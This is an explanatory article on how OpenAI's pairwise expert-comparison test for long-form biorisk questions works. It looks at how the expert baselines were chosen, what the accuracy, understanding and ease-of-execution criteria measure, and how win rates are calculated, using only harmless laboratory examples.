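# Pairwise win rates against expert answers in long-form biorisk evaluations

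## What the expert comparison test is and how it is run

In an expert comparison, a biologist reads two answers to the same question, one from an AI model and one from a human expert, and picks the better one. OpenAI has used this test on questions about creating biological threats. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, September 12, 2024) reported that biologists preferred the answer from o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on accuracy in 72% of comparisons. This share is called the model's win rate. A win rate of 50% would mean that evaluators preferred the model's answers as often as the experts' answers.

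The biologists who judge the pairs are the evaluators. Other biologists wrote the human answers, the "expert answers", in an earlier study.

### Why OpenAI runs the test

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model for safety and what it found. OpenAI's cards include how often a model refuses harmful requests, what outside testers got it to do, and the results of evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for tracking catastrophic risks. At the time of the expert comparisons, the framework had four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence in each category and rated the risk Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was rated Medium or below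 with safety measures in place.

The worry about biology is that a model might help a malicious person do something they could not otherwise do. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes two ways this could happen. A model could make information about known threats easier to get, or it could help someone devise a new threat. OpenAI chose to test for easier access first, reasoning that the main strength of language models was pulling together existing written material.

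That choice explains why the questions are long-form rather than multiple-choice. They ask for a written answer, often a whole procedure. OpenAI wrote its questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The questions test protocols, planning and tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that people in a field rarely write down). OpenAI still used questions of this design, graded by rubric, in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

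The questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI's cards name the stages without defining them, but later work on similar chains of stages gives a fair idea of what each involves:

- Ideation: choosing a biological agent and making a plan.
- Acquisition: obtaining the agent or the materials for it.
- Magnification: producing more of it.
- Formulation: putting it into a stable, usable form.
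- Release: spreading it.

The descriptions of ideation, acquisition, formulation and release follow *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which builds its own model of biological risk on OpenAI's stages. That paper does not describe magnification. The nearest equivalent is the "production" stage in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers work from bench scale to larger quantities.

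### The January 2024 study

The five stages and the partnership with Gryphon Scientific go back to an experiment that OpenAI published on January 31, 2024. It aimed to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs with a model than with existing resources such as the internet. The experiment did not use pairwise judging.

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students with at least one university-level biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned half to work with the internet alone and half to work with the internet plus GPT-4, its leading model at the time. Every participant attempted five written tasks, one per stage, in random order. Each task concerned a different process and a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a complete plan. Participants worked in supervised sessions of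 up to five hours, and the median participant finished in about three.

A specialist from Gryphon Scientific then scored the answers from 1 to 10 against a rubric, without knowing whether a participant had used the model. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI also checked them with an automated grader. The accuracy score measured whether an answer included all the key steps. Participants who missed an early step earned nothing for the more advanced ones, since in a laboratory the early failure would have ended the attempt.

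Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 points for students. Completeness, a separate score for supporting detail, rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

The null result is weaker evidence than it may appear. With about 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI also applied a Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance findings by tightening the significance threshold as the number of tests grows. It does not give the divisor it used, but five measures, five tasks and two groups would make fifty tests, lowering the usual 5% threshold to 0.1%. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had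 tested only that measure, without a correction. It also questioned whether the usual statistical caution suits this kind of work, because missing a real danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

The larger gain among experts could reflect their skill, the less restricted model they used, or both. Experts used a research-only GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, while students used the standard version. By one automated count, about 10% of student conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of expert conversations.

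People with access to the model tended to write longer answers with more relevant details. OpenAI could not tell whether these answers were really more complete, or whether people working from web pages had found the same details but not written them down.

### From helping people to answering alone

OpenAI repeated the exercise with its next major model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that experts and novices were randomly assigned to answer with only the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research-only GPT-4o that did not refuse. The tasks again covered all five stages. The expert comparison draws its expert answers from the highest-scoring ones written by experts who had only the internet.

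Comparing two answers makes sense only if they address the same question, so the comparison must use questions that OpenAI had already put to people in the GPT-4o evaluation. OpenAI has not disclosed whether that set includes any of the five January tasks.

The new test also changed what OpenAI was measuring. In January 2024, people used the model as an aid, and the score measured how well they did. In an expert comparison, the model writes its answer alone, and that answer is compared with one from an expert who had the internet but no model. Because nobody in the test uses the model's help, the result measures how good the answer looks to a specialist, and any uplift has to be inferred.

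### Models before and after safety training

When a model refuses to answer a dangerous question, the tester learns little about what it knows. OpenAI handled this in the January study by using the research-only GPT-4, and turned the idea into a standard pair of labels in its system cards.

A pre-mitigation model is a research version without the additional safety training that a post-mitigation model receives for launch. According to the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the company trains pre-mitigation versions to be helpful even when the answer would be unsafe. OpenAI trains the two versions differently after the initial stage of learning from text, so they differ in more than whether they refuse.

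OpenAI collected expert comparisons for both the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions of its reasoning models. It publishes overall win rates only for the pre-mitigation versions, because the post-mitigation ones consistently refused on certain stages. The 72% win rate for o1-preview therefore comes from a model that OpenAI never released. So does the win rate for the older model on the chart, which OpenAI labels "GPT-4o" and identifies as a pre-mitigation version only in the accompanying text.

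### One comparison, step by step

OpenAI has not published a worked example, and the real questions are sensitive, so here is a harmless invented question from a teaching laboratory: "How would you run a gel to check that a PCR has copied a DNA fragment 500 base pairs long?" PCR makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. The gel is a thin slab of jelly. An electric current pulls the DNA through it, and short pieces travel farther than long ones.

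First, OpenAI needs one answer from the model and one from an expert. It picks the expert answer at random from the three highest-scoring ones already on file and formats it so that differences in style matter less. For example, the expert answer might be six terse lines that recommend a 1.5% gel, which suits fragments of 500 base pairs, and load the sample beside a "ladder", a mixture of DNA pieces of known length used to measure the fragments. The model's answer might be longer, explaining the purpose of each step and giving exact volumes and running times, but recommend a 0.7% gel, which is better suited to much longer fragments and would give a poor reading at 500 base pairs.

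Next, an evaluator with a PhD reads both answers and makes three separate choices:

1. Accuracy: which answer addresses the question more accurately? The evaluator spots the wrong gel strength and picks the expert answer.
2. Understanding: which answer is easier to understand? The evaluator picks the model's, because it gives reasons.
3. Ease of execution: which procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory? The evaluator picks the model's again, because a student could follow it without looking up any quantities.

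The pair then enters the data as one comparison with three verdicts, a loss for the model on accuracy and a win on each of the other two criteria. OpenAI pools each model's verdicts across stages and reports a separate win rate for each criterion, so there is no single overall winner. A model can beat the experts comfortably on one criterion and only match them on another, as o1-mini, the smaller model in the same release, did in the first round of results.

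The evaluator in this example compares the two answers without scoring either one. Picking the expert answer on accuracy records only that the evaluator found it more accurate, not how much more accurate it was or whether it would have worked. The evaluator judges "ease of execution" by reading the answers, without running the gel.

OpenAI leaves much of the procedure unstated. It does not say which answer evaluators see first, whether they may call a tie, or whether they know which answer came from a model, though it did say that graders in the January 2024 study could not see who had used a model. It also does not give the number of questions or the mix of stages. Its overview of the evaluations says the comparison questions concern carrying out laboratory tasks. That description fits ideation poorly, since ideation is mostly planning, but the published win rates are "aggregated across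 stages" with no list of the stages included.

### The three cards that report it

Expert comparisons appear in three system cards published within five months. The first two are both titled *OpenAI o1 System Card*. The September 2024 card covers o1-preview and o1-mini, and the December 5 card (OpenAI, 2024) covers the full o1 model. OpenAI published the third card, on o3-mini, on January 31, 2025.

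| Card | Date | Model versions compared | Evaluators | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on o1-preview and o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 5 | 44 | 5,575 |
| OpenAI, on o1 | December 5, 2024 | 7 | 46 | "thousands" |
| OpenAI, on o3-mini | January 31, 2025 | 9 | 46 | "thousands" |

The model versions include both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models, so the published win rates are based on only part of each total. In the September card, the average evaluator judged about 127 pairs. OpenAI does not report how evenly it divided the work among evaluators or how many comparisons each model received.

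The description of the procedure hardly changes from one card to the next. Each new card keeps all the earlier models and adds more, while the number of evaluators barely changes. This pattern would fit OpenAI adding to a single pool of judgments, in which case the three sets of results overlap and are not independent runs of the test. It would also fit a fresh round each time with mostly the same people. It is not clear from the later cards which happened, and because they replace an exact count with "thousands", a reader cannot work out how many new comparisons each one contributed.

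In September 2024, the test was one of six biological evaluations that OpenAI listed, alongside rubric grading of the same kind of long-form question and a week-long trial in which six experts worked with the model. By December the list had grown to ten and covered chemical as well as biological threats, and it stayed at ten for o3-mini. The Safety Advisory Group had all of these results when it assessed each model, but OpenAI does not disclose how much weight the group gave the win rates.

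## The expert answer that the model must beat

A model's win rate depends partly on the expert answers it is compared with. OpenAI calls these answers "verified expert responses" and explains the phrase only through the selection rule already described. Each is a random pick from the three highest-scoring answers by internet-only experts in the GPT-4o evaluation, reformatted to reduce differences in style. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* uses the same wording and also calls them "independent expert answers".

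The three are presumably the best three for each question. OpenAI does not say which score it used to rank them.

### The experts behind the answers

In the August 2024 *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI does not say how many experts worked with only the internet, how it recruited them, what qualifications they had, how long they had or what it paid them. It is also unclear whether they could use AI tools other than GPT-4o, such as search engines with AI summaries.

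The *GPT-4o System Card* reports the experts' and novices' scores only in a chart, which is titled "Biological evaluation pass rates" in the web version and shows three bars for each group at each stage. In a 2024 blog post, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Luca Righetti, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, put the scores at roughly 30–50% for experts with the internet and 20–30% for novices with the internet. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the system card when it came out, found it puzzling that novices scored about as well as experts.

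If Righetti's figures are right, a typical expert answer was at least as likely to fail as to pass, whatever OpenAI counted as a pass. The answers the model must beat are therefore strong mostly because they are the top three, rather than because experts wrote them.

The January 2024 study is the best available guide to how such a group might have worked. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. The experts worked at a secure site without their phones. A supervisor watched their screens, and anyone in the internet-only group who used generative AI could be disqualified. OpenAI does not say whether it kept these rules for the GPT-4o evaluation.

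### Four meanings of "verified"

A reader could take "verified" in at least four ways, and OpenAI's cards support only one of them clearly.

| Possible meaning | What OpenAI's cards disclose |
|---|---|
| A qualified person wrote the answer | OpenAI calls the writers experts but gives no degrees or experience |
| The answer scored highly on a rubric | It was among the top three from the internet-only experts, but OpenAI does not give its score |
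| Other experts checked the answer | OpenAI does not say who graded the answers or whether anyone checked the grades |
| The procedure worked in a laboratory | OpenAI reports no laboratory test |

The GPT-4o card does not mention a second expert confirming the grades, as happened in the January study. If OpenAI did have one confirm them, the third meaning would partly hold.

A top-three ranking is also only relative. In the January study, OpenAI counted an accuracy score of 10 as successfully completing the task, and very few of the 100 participants scored 9 or 10 on any task except ideation. If the GPT-4o questions were as hard, some of the "verified" answers may have lacked steps that the rubric required.

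The fourth meaning matters most for the "ease of execution" criterion, where an evaluator compares two untested texts. OpenAI has good reason not to test dangerous procedures in a laboratory, so a "verified" answer is one that graders read and rated well.

### How the choice of opponent moves the win rate

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose ten experts answer the question about running a DNA gel. Each answer's true quality is the average score out of 10 that it would get from a very large number of careful graders. In practice, one grader scores each answer and is sometimes too generous or too harsh.

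| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Grader's score | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The grader's top three are experts B, C and D. Expert A wrote the best answer but received a harsh grade, while Expert D wrote an average answer and received a generous grade.

Suppose a model writes an answer with a true quality of 6.5, and evaluators always pick the better answer. The model's win rate then depends on which expert answers it is compared with. The last column shows the result if every expert had worked harder and written an answer one point better.

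| Opponent | Average true quality | Model's win rate | Win rate if every expert answer were one point better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten, at random | 6.0 | 70% | 40% |
| The grader's top three (B, C, D) | 7.0 | 33% | 0% |
| The true top three (A, B, C) | 8.0 | 0% | 0% |

The model's answer is the same throughout, yet its win rate runs from 0% to 70%. Three things move it.

**Choosing the top scorers makes the expert answers harder to beat.** The model beats most of the ten experts but only one of the grader's top three. A 50% win rate against OpenAI's expert answers would therefore mean that the model matches some of the better answers in the group, a higher standard than matching the average expert.

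The gap between the top three experts and the group's average depends on the size of the group. If scores follow a bell curve, the top three of ten people average about 1.1 standard deviations above the group's mean. The top three of 25, about the size of the internet-only expert group in January 2024, average about 1.6. Without knowing the size of the GPT-4o group, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how selective its "top three" was.

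**Noisy grades make it easier again.** The three chosen answers have an average score of 8, but their true quality averages only 7. This happens whenever someone picks winners by an imperfect measure, because a high score tends to reflect both a good answer and a lucky grade. A common approximation is:

expected quality = group average + r × (score − group average)

Here r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If r is 0.5, an answer that scores 8 in a group averaging 6 has an expected quality of 7. With perfect grading, r is 1 and the expected quality equals the score. Detailed rubrics and a second grader raise r, but OpenAI has not published any measure of how well its graders agreed.

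**Working conditions can also make the expert answer easier to beat.** Participants in the January study spent about 20 to 30 minutes on each task. They did so by choice, since only two of the 100 failed to finish within the session. The experts could have done more but may have had little reason to. OpenAI acknowledged that a malicious person would be unlikely to face such tight time limits. An expert with a week and a strong motive would probably write a better answer.

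Keeping AI away from the experts also makes their answers easier to beat, since the January experts with GPT-4 scored somewhat higher on average than those without it. There is good reason for the restriction, because an expert answer written with a chatbot's help would blur the comparison with existing resources. But it means the win rate doesn't measure how the model compares with an expert who uses AI.

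Some of these effects raise the win rate and others lower it, and OpenAI has not published enough to estimate their net result. The 72% accuracy win rate for o1-preview could mean that it outdid several excellent answers, or only a few quick ones that a grader happened to like.

### The same problem in other tests

OpenAI's results show that whether a model beats experts can depend on the baseline. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the pre-mitigation version of o3-mini scored 68%, above the 80th-percentile expert's 63% but well below the experts' "consensus" score of 80%.

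More recent evaluations also use different expert baselines. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tasks for AI agents, uses the mean expert score. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task, but guarantees only two attempts per task. Under the bell-curve assumption, the better of two attempts averages only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, which would make it easier to beat than the top three of ten.

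*TasteVal* did more to help its experts perform well, however, by paying each one to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. A small group of well-prepared people may be harder to beat than the best members of a large group who answer quickly, so readers can't judge the strength of a baseline from the selection rule alone.

### Using the same answers for every model

OpenAI drew from the same top-three answers in all three cards, which makes the models easier to compare. If each model were judged against different experts, a higher win rate might only mean that the new experts were worse. Reusing the answers also saves money and avoids exposing more people to sensitive questions, which OpenAI gave as a reason for keeping the January study small.

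The drawback is that every result depends on a handful of texts. In the gel example, D's average answer makes up a third of the opponents, and any decent model will beat it in every round. That inflates every model's win rate, which has little effect on how the models rank but does much more to undermine the claim that a model has passed the 50% line and "outperformed" the experts, because no later result corrects the error. Having few distinct answers also makes the win rates less precise.

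Repetition could affect the evaluators as well. If the test had one question per stage, there would be at most 15 different expert answers, and an evaluator who judged 127 pairs, the September 2024 average, would see each one about eight times. The evaluator could then easily recognize the repeated text as the human answer. This is less likely if the test had more questions.

Fixed expert answers also become less useful as models improve. Once models win almost every comparison, the win rate no longer separates good models from better ones. Models have already outscored human experts on other tests of biological knowledge. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that OpenAI model scored higher than any human expert on all four of the biosecurity group's knowledge benchmarks, as earlier OpenAI models had.

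### What guidance on human baselines asks for

Since these cards came out, researchers have set clearer standards for reporting human baselines. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. For human baselines, they drew heavily on Wei and colleagues (2025). Each item has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit.

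| What the checklist asks for | What OpenAI disclosed about its expert answers |
|---|---|
| Number of people | Nothing |
| Qualifications and field | Only that they were biology experts |
| How they were recruited | Nothing |
| Human scores, with a measure of uncertainty | A chart of pass rates for the whole group, in the GPT-4o card; no scores for the chosen answers |
| Differences between the human and AI tests | That it reformatted the expert answers |
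| Time allowed | Nothing |
| Resources available | The internet |
| Incentives and time spent | Nothing |

The checklist has three items on human baselines, covering the people, their scores and their working conditions. The three cards with expert comparisons do not meet the minimum for any of these items. McCaslin and colleagues published the checklist seven months after the last of those cards, so OpenAI could not have followed it. The baselines may still be good, because the checklist measures how well a company reports a test.

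OpenAI has reported other baselines more fully. In the same card as the o3-mini expert comparisons, OpenAI said it recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience for a test on fixing faulty laboratory protocols, and gave both their median and consensus scores.

OpenAI's next major report still gave little detail about the long-form biorisk questions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the report on o3, a model released in April 2025. OpenAI at least partly met 8 of the 22 applicable criteria for the long-form questions, compared with 11 of 20 for the protocol test. These figures cover the whole checklist and the rubric-graded version of the questions, so they are only indirect evidence about the expert comparisons.

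*ABC-Bench* gives a fuller account of how its experts were chosen and monitored. Experts needed a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work, and two years of Python programming. The researchers checked résumés, allowed up to five hours per task and paid $200 for each one completed. To enforce a ban on AI use, they took screenshots and compared the submissions with answers from AI models.

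The guidance differs on which people a model should be compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a way to compare AI with people across many abilities, recommends a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. McCaslin and colleagues favor experts for biological threats, because people often treat expert performance as the mark of high competence. A representative sample would suit OpenAI's question poorly, since few adults could answer it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also advises giving people and AI the same instructions, answer format and tools, which is more useful here. The experts had internet access, but OpenAI does not say what tools the models had when answering.

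McCaslin and colleagues warn that a baseline from people who had too little time or motivation can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Picking the top three answers carries the opposite risk, which is more worrying in a safety test. A model could lose to those answers and still write better than most experts.

OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the number of experts, their qualifications, the time they spent and the scores of the chosen answers, none of which would help anyone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing riskier details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing its statement on what it found.

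## What accuracy, understanding and ease of execution measure

In all three cards, OpenAI uses the same short phrases to describe the evaluator's three choices, and gives these choices only as examples. The evaluator picks the more accurate answer, the clearer answer and the procedure that is easier to carry out. Evaluators may have had fuller instructions, but OpenAI has not published them.

| Pre-mitigation model | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of execution |
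|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| o1 | 75% | 69% | 80% |
| o3-mini | above o1 | above o1 | above o1 |

The first three rows come from the September 2024 card and the o1 row from the December card. The text of the January card gives no percentages for o3-mini. OpenAI writes only that the model outperformed o1 and the experts on all three criteria.

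### Accuracy

A biologist can judge much of an answer's accuracy by reading it. In the gel example, an evaluator who knows the technique can spot the wrong gel strength without a laboratory. Evaluators can also check that the steps are in a workable order and that the answer addresses the question. Unfamiliar quantities and timings are harder to judge, because people often have to try them to find out whether they suit their equipment and samples.

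The criterion also leaves evaluators to decide how to weigh different faults. One answer might contain three small errors and the other a single serious one, or one might get a point wrong that the other omits. *From Intention To Implementation* (2024), which tested a system that writes biomedical protocols, used a narrower measure. Three experts marked each step of 18 protocols as correct or incorrect. Their agreement was high, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. All 18 protocols served the same research objective, so the experts had time to learn the subject. OpenAI has not reported how often its evaluators agreed with each other.

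Experts can also agree and be wrong, and other results in OpenAI's cards suggest they miss many errors. OpenAI's test on fixing faulty protocols had 108 questions, each with a gross error planted in a common published procedure. Each question described the result of following the faulty version and asked how to fix it. The 19 PhD scientists had a median score of 42%. Their consensus score was 57% in OpenAI's December card and 54% in the January card, which does not explain the change. On BioLP-Bench, which *K-Bench* (2026) describes as a test of finding errors planted in laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%.

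The evaluators in an expert comparison have less information, because nobody tells them that a procedure contains an error or what happened when someone ran it. But their task is easier in that they only have to pick the better answer, not write a correction. If the two answers disagree about a step, the evaluators also know to check that step.

### Understanding

An evaluator can tell which answer is easier for them to understand by reading both. But the evaluator has a PhD, and a specialist may find a terse answer clear when a student would be lost, or may find a patient explanation tedious. OpenAI's description does not specify which reader the evaluator should have in mind.

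This matters because OpenAI's tests partly concern how a model could help people with less training. In the week-long trial of o1-preview, two of the six biologists told OpenAI that the model helped by organizing results and explaining technical protocols in plainer language. An expert who considered only their own needs might give a model little credit for this help.

An answer can also be clear but wrong. GPT-4o did best on understanding, with a 61.2% win rate, and roughly matched the experts on accuracy. Its answers were apparently easier to follow than the experts' but no more accurate.

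### Ease of execution

OpenAI describes ease of execution in two ways. According to the text, evaluators choose the procedure that is easier to execute, which is a judgment about effort. The September chart's heading, "Ease of Successful Execution in Wet Lab", also includes the chance of success. (A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle chemicals and living material.)

The two can conflict when an answer leaves out a necessary step. Suppose both answers to the gel question recommend the right gel, but only Answer A tells the student to add a stain that makes DNA visible. Answer B is otherwise identical, so it is less work, with one fewer step and one fewer chemical. But a student who follows it will run the gel correctly and won't be able to see the DNA.

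| What the evaluator thinks the question is | Notices the missing stain | Misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Which procedure is less work? | Picks B | Picks B |
| Which procedure is easier to complete successfully? | Picks A | Picks B |

An evaluator picks the more useful answer only if they read the question in the sense the chart uses and also notice the gap. Most biologists would notice a missing gel stain, but they would be more likely to miss a gap in a long procedure they had never carried out.

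Shorter procedures are often more likely to work, which makes the omission of a necessary step harder to spot. If a procedure has eight steps and a student has a 95% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all eight right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Removing an unnecessary step raises it to 70%. Removing a necessary step looks like the same kind of simplification on the page, but it lowers the chance of a useful result to zero.

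External scientists who tried the o1-series models on ordinary scientific tasks found that the models sometimes left out important safety information, such as warnings about explosion hazards. The biologists in the week-long trial reported that o1-preview struggled with details in extremely long protocols. Neither group measured how often these problems occurred in the expert comparisons.

A scoring system can catch omissions by checking for them separately. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), which describes a robotic system for biology experiments, graded 376 written protocols against a checklist for each task. A protocol earned points for each required function it turned into a procedure. Structure, including reading order and concision, counted for only 10 of the 100 points. A well-organized answer that left out the stain would still lose the points for it.

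Ease also depends on who is doing the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that a lack of skill often holds untrained people back more than a lack of knowledge does. In a larger trial, described in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Both the participants who could use AI models and those who could not rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model. The trial's main paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), suggests that demonstrations may be better than text for teaching skills such as keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. An evaluator with years of practice may overlook the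 need for those skills and rate a procedure as easy because it would be easy for them.

### How well experts can predict results from a written protocol

The closest evidence comes from attempts to repeat published experiments. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers gave enough detail for the team to write a protocol without asking the original authors for clarification. The team then wrote full protocols, often with those authors' help, and expert reviewers had to approve each one before lab work began.

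Laboratories started 76 of the experiments with approved protocols. They needed to change the protocol in 51 (67%) and could make all the necessary changes in only 21. Many of the changes were small, such as a different concentration of an antibody, and research on living cells and animals is less predictable than routine laboratory work. Even so, the reviewers had fuller protocols than a typical long-form answer would contain, and the protocols they approved often did not run as written.

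Forecasts of the project's results were also too optimistic. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, surveyed 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees about the first six studies. The researchers gave an average chance of 75% that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five repeats with results found one. Researchers were somewhat less accurate about work in their own specialty, which is a problem for a test that relies on specialists.

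This evidence is weaker than it looks. The forecasters were predicting whether a finding would hold up, and a finding can fail because the original claim was false, even if the procedure is carried out perfectly. All five findings failed, so anyone inclined to predict failure would also have looked skilled. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that groups of people have predicted replications quite well in the social and behavioral sciences.

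In one case involving AI, judgments from reading agreed with laboratory results. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the first models whose experimental protocols its assessors judged accurate appeared in late 2024. Later work showed that the protocols were feasible in a wet lab. This is encouraging for the accuracy criterion, although a feasible protocol may still be hard for a beginner to carry out.

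Experts can therefore probably judge routine procedures fairly well by reading them, but less well when success depends on details that people discover in the lab. OpenAI designed its long-form questions to test tacit knowledge, so answers to at least some of them are harder to judge this way.

### Why o1-mini did so well on one criterion

The September results for o1-mini are the best evidence that evaluators judged the criteria separately. Evaluators preferred its answers to expert answers in 79.6% of comparisons on ease of execution but only 50.6% on understanding. The larger o1-preview had a win rate 19 percentage points higher than o1-mini's on understanding but 5 points lower on ease of execution.

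o1-mini's win rates of 79.6% and 50.6% mean that evaluators favored different answers on those two criteria in at least 29% of its comparisons, assuming they gave a clear verdict on both every time. Chance could produce a gap that size only if o1-mini had very few comparisons. If evaluators had formed one overall impression and chosen the same answer on all three criteria, the three win rates would have been almost identical.

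OpenAI does not explain the split and has published none of the answers. o1-mini may have written short, direct procedures with little explanation, which would be easy to carry out but no easier to understand than an expert's notes. Or it may have left out steps, as in the gel example. Its accuracy win rate was 5 points below o1-preview's, which is consistent with omissions but doesn't confirm them. But o1-mini beat the experts on accuracy about two-thirds of the time, so frequent and obvious omissions seem unlikely.

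The December card describes o1 as similar to o1-preview and o1-mini, "especially on accuracy and understanding". But o1's win rate on understanding was 69%, which is not similar to o1-mini's September result. Readers who rely on OpenAI's summary could miss this difference, which is the most informative one in the table.

### When one judgment affects another

The o1-mini results show that evaluators did not give one overall verdict, but a good impression of one quality could still have raised their ratings of the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. For example, an evaluator who enjoys reading a clear answer may also judge it more accurate and easier to carry out.

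Song and Schwarz (2010) describe experiments that show how this could happen. People read the same exercise instructions in either a clear font or one that was hard to read. Those who read the clear font expected the exercise to take 8.2 minutes, while those who read the other font expected 15.1. They had mistaken the effort of reading for the effort of exercising. In other experiments, people were more likely to accept a statement as true when its color made it easy to read.

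Ease of reading may also make people less careful. When researchers asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, 7% of people reading a clear font noticed that it should have been Noah, compared with 40% of those reading a difficult font. For the same reason, an evaluator could fail to notice that a smoothly written answer leaves out a stain.

These experiments tested ordinary readers, who had little reason to check the text closely, and mostly varied how it looked. PhD biologists comparing two procedures should be harder to mislead, and OpenAI's reformatting may have removed some visual differences. The finding about careful reading also needs some caution, because a related claim, that a difficult font helps people solve logic problems, failed when a large project repeated the experiment, according to *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

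OpenAI could look for a halo effect by checking how often the verdicts match within each comparison. Win rates alone cannot show this. Here are two invented sets of 100 comparisons in which a model wins 70% on accuracy and 70% on ease of execution:

| Verdicts in each comparison | Criteria unrelated | Criteria always match |
|---|---|---|
| Model wins on both | 49 | 70 |
| Model wins on accuracy only | 21 | 0 |
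| Model wins on ease only | 21 | 0 |
| Expert wins on both | 9 | 30 |

Verdicts on the criteria could match closely without a halo effect, because a writer who knows a procedure well will tend to describe it both more accurately and in a form that is easier to carry out. OpenAI could test for a halo effect by asking different evaluators to judge each criterion. If the verdicts then matched less often, a halo effect probably caused the extra agreement in the original data. OpenAI could also add a technical error to an answer without changing how clearly it reads, and see whether the understanding score falls.

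The published figures limit how closely the verdicts could match for o1-mini, but they are much less informative about o1-preview. Its win rates on understanding and ease of execution differ by only 4.8 points, so evaluators could have given the same verdict on both criteria in about 95% of its comparisons. The figures are also consistent with unrelated verdicts.

### Why the three win rates should stay separate

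Averaging the three win rates into a single score would hide the differences between them. The average for o1-mini would be 65.9%, although it is on par with experts on understanding and has a large lead on ease of execution. Averaging would also give gains in readability and accuracy equal weight, and OpenAI has given no reason to do so.

Averaging is especially misleading when an answer would fail in the laboratory. In the first gel example, the model's average would be 67%, even though a student who followed its answer would get a poor result. If there is a halo effect, averaging also counts one favorable impression up to three times.

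A more useful single number would be the share of comparisons in which the model won on both accuracy and ease of execution. For o1-preview, the published win rates give only a range for this share, from 46.7% if the model never lost on both criteria in the same comparison to 72.4% if it won on ease every time it won on accuracy. OpenAI could calculate the exact figure from the verdicts it already has.

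## How a win rate is computed, with ties and refusals

A win rate is an estimate of a probability. Suppose someone picks one of OpenAI's questions at random, then one of the model's answers to it, one of the top-three expert answers and one of the evaluators. The probability to estimate is

p = P(the evaluator prefers the model's answer to the expert's)

and the simplest estimate is the number of wins divided by the number of comparisons:

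estimated p = W / n

Accuracy, understanding and ease of execution each have their own p.

This is the natural reading of OpenAI's win rate, although OpenAI never defines it this way. OpenAI was more explicit about ChangeMyView, a persuasion test in the September 2024 card that uses arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. That test was meant to measure the probability that a random model argument is rated higher than a random human one. Evaluators rated each argument separately from 1 to 5, so many pairs must have had equal ratings. OpenAI does not explain how it counted these ties.

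A model can have a win rate, W / n, of 70% by winning seven in ten comparisons on every question, or by winning every comparison on 70% of the questions and none on the rest. These are very different models with the same win rate, so a 70% win rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has the better answer to 70% of the questions.

The simple estimate also gives every comparison equal weight, so an evaluator who judged 300 pairs has three times the influence of one who judged 100. If OpenAI divided the work unevenly, its win rates depend more on the evaluators who judged the most pairs and the questions that came up most often.

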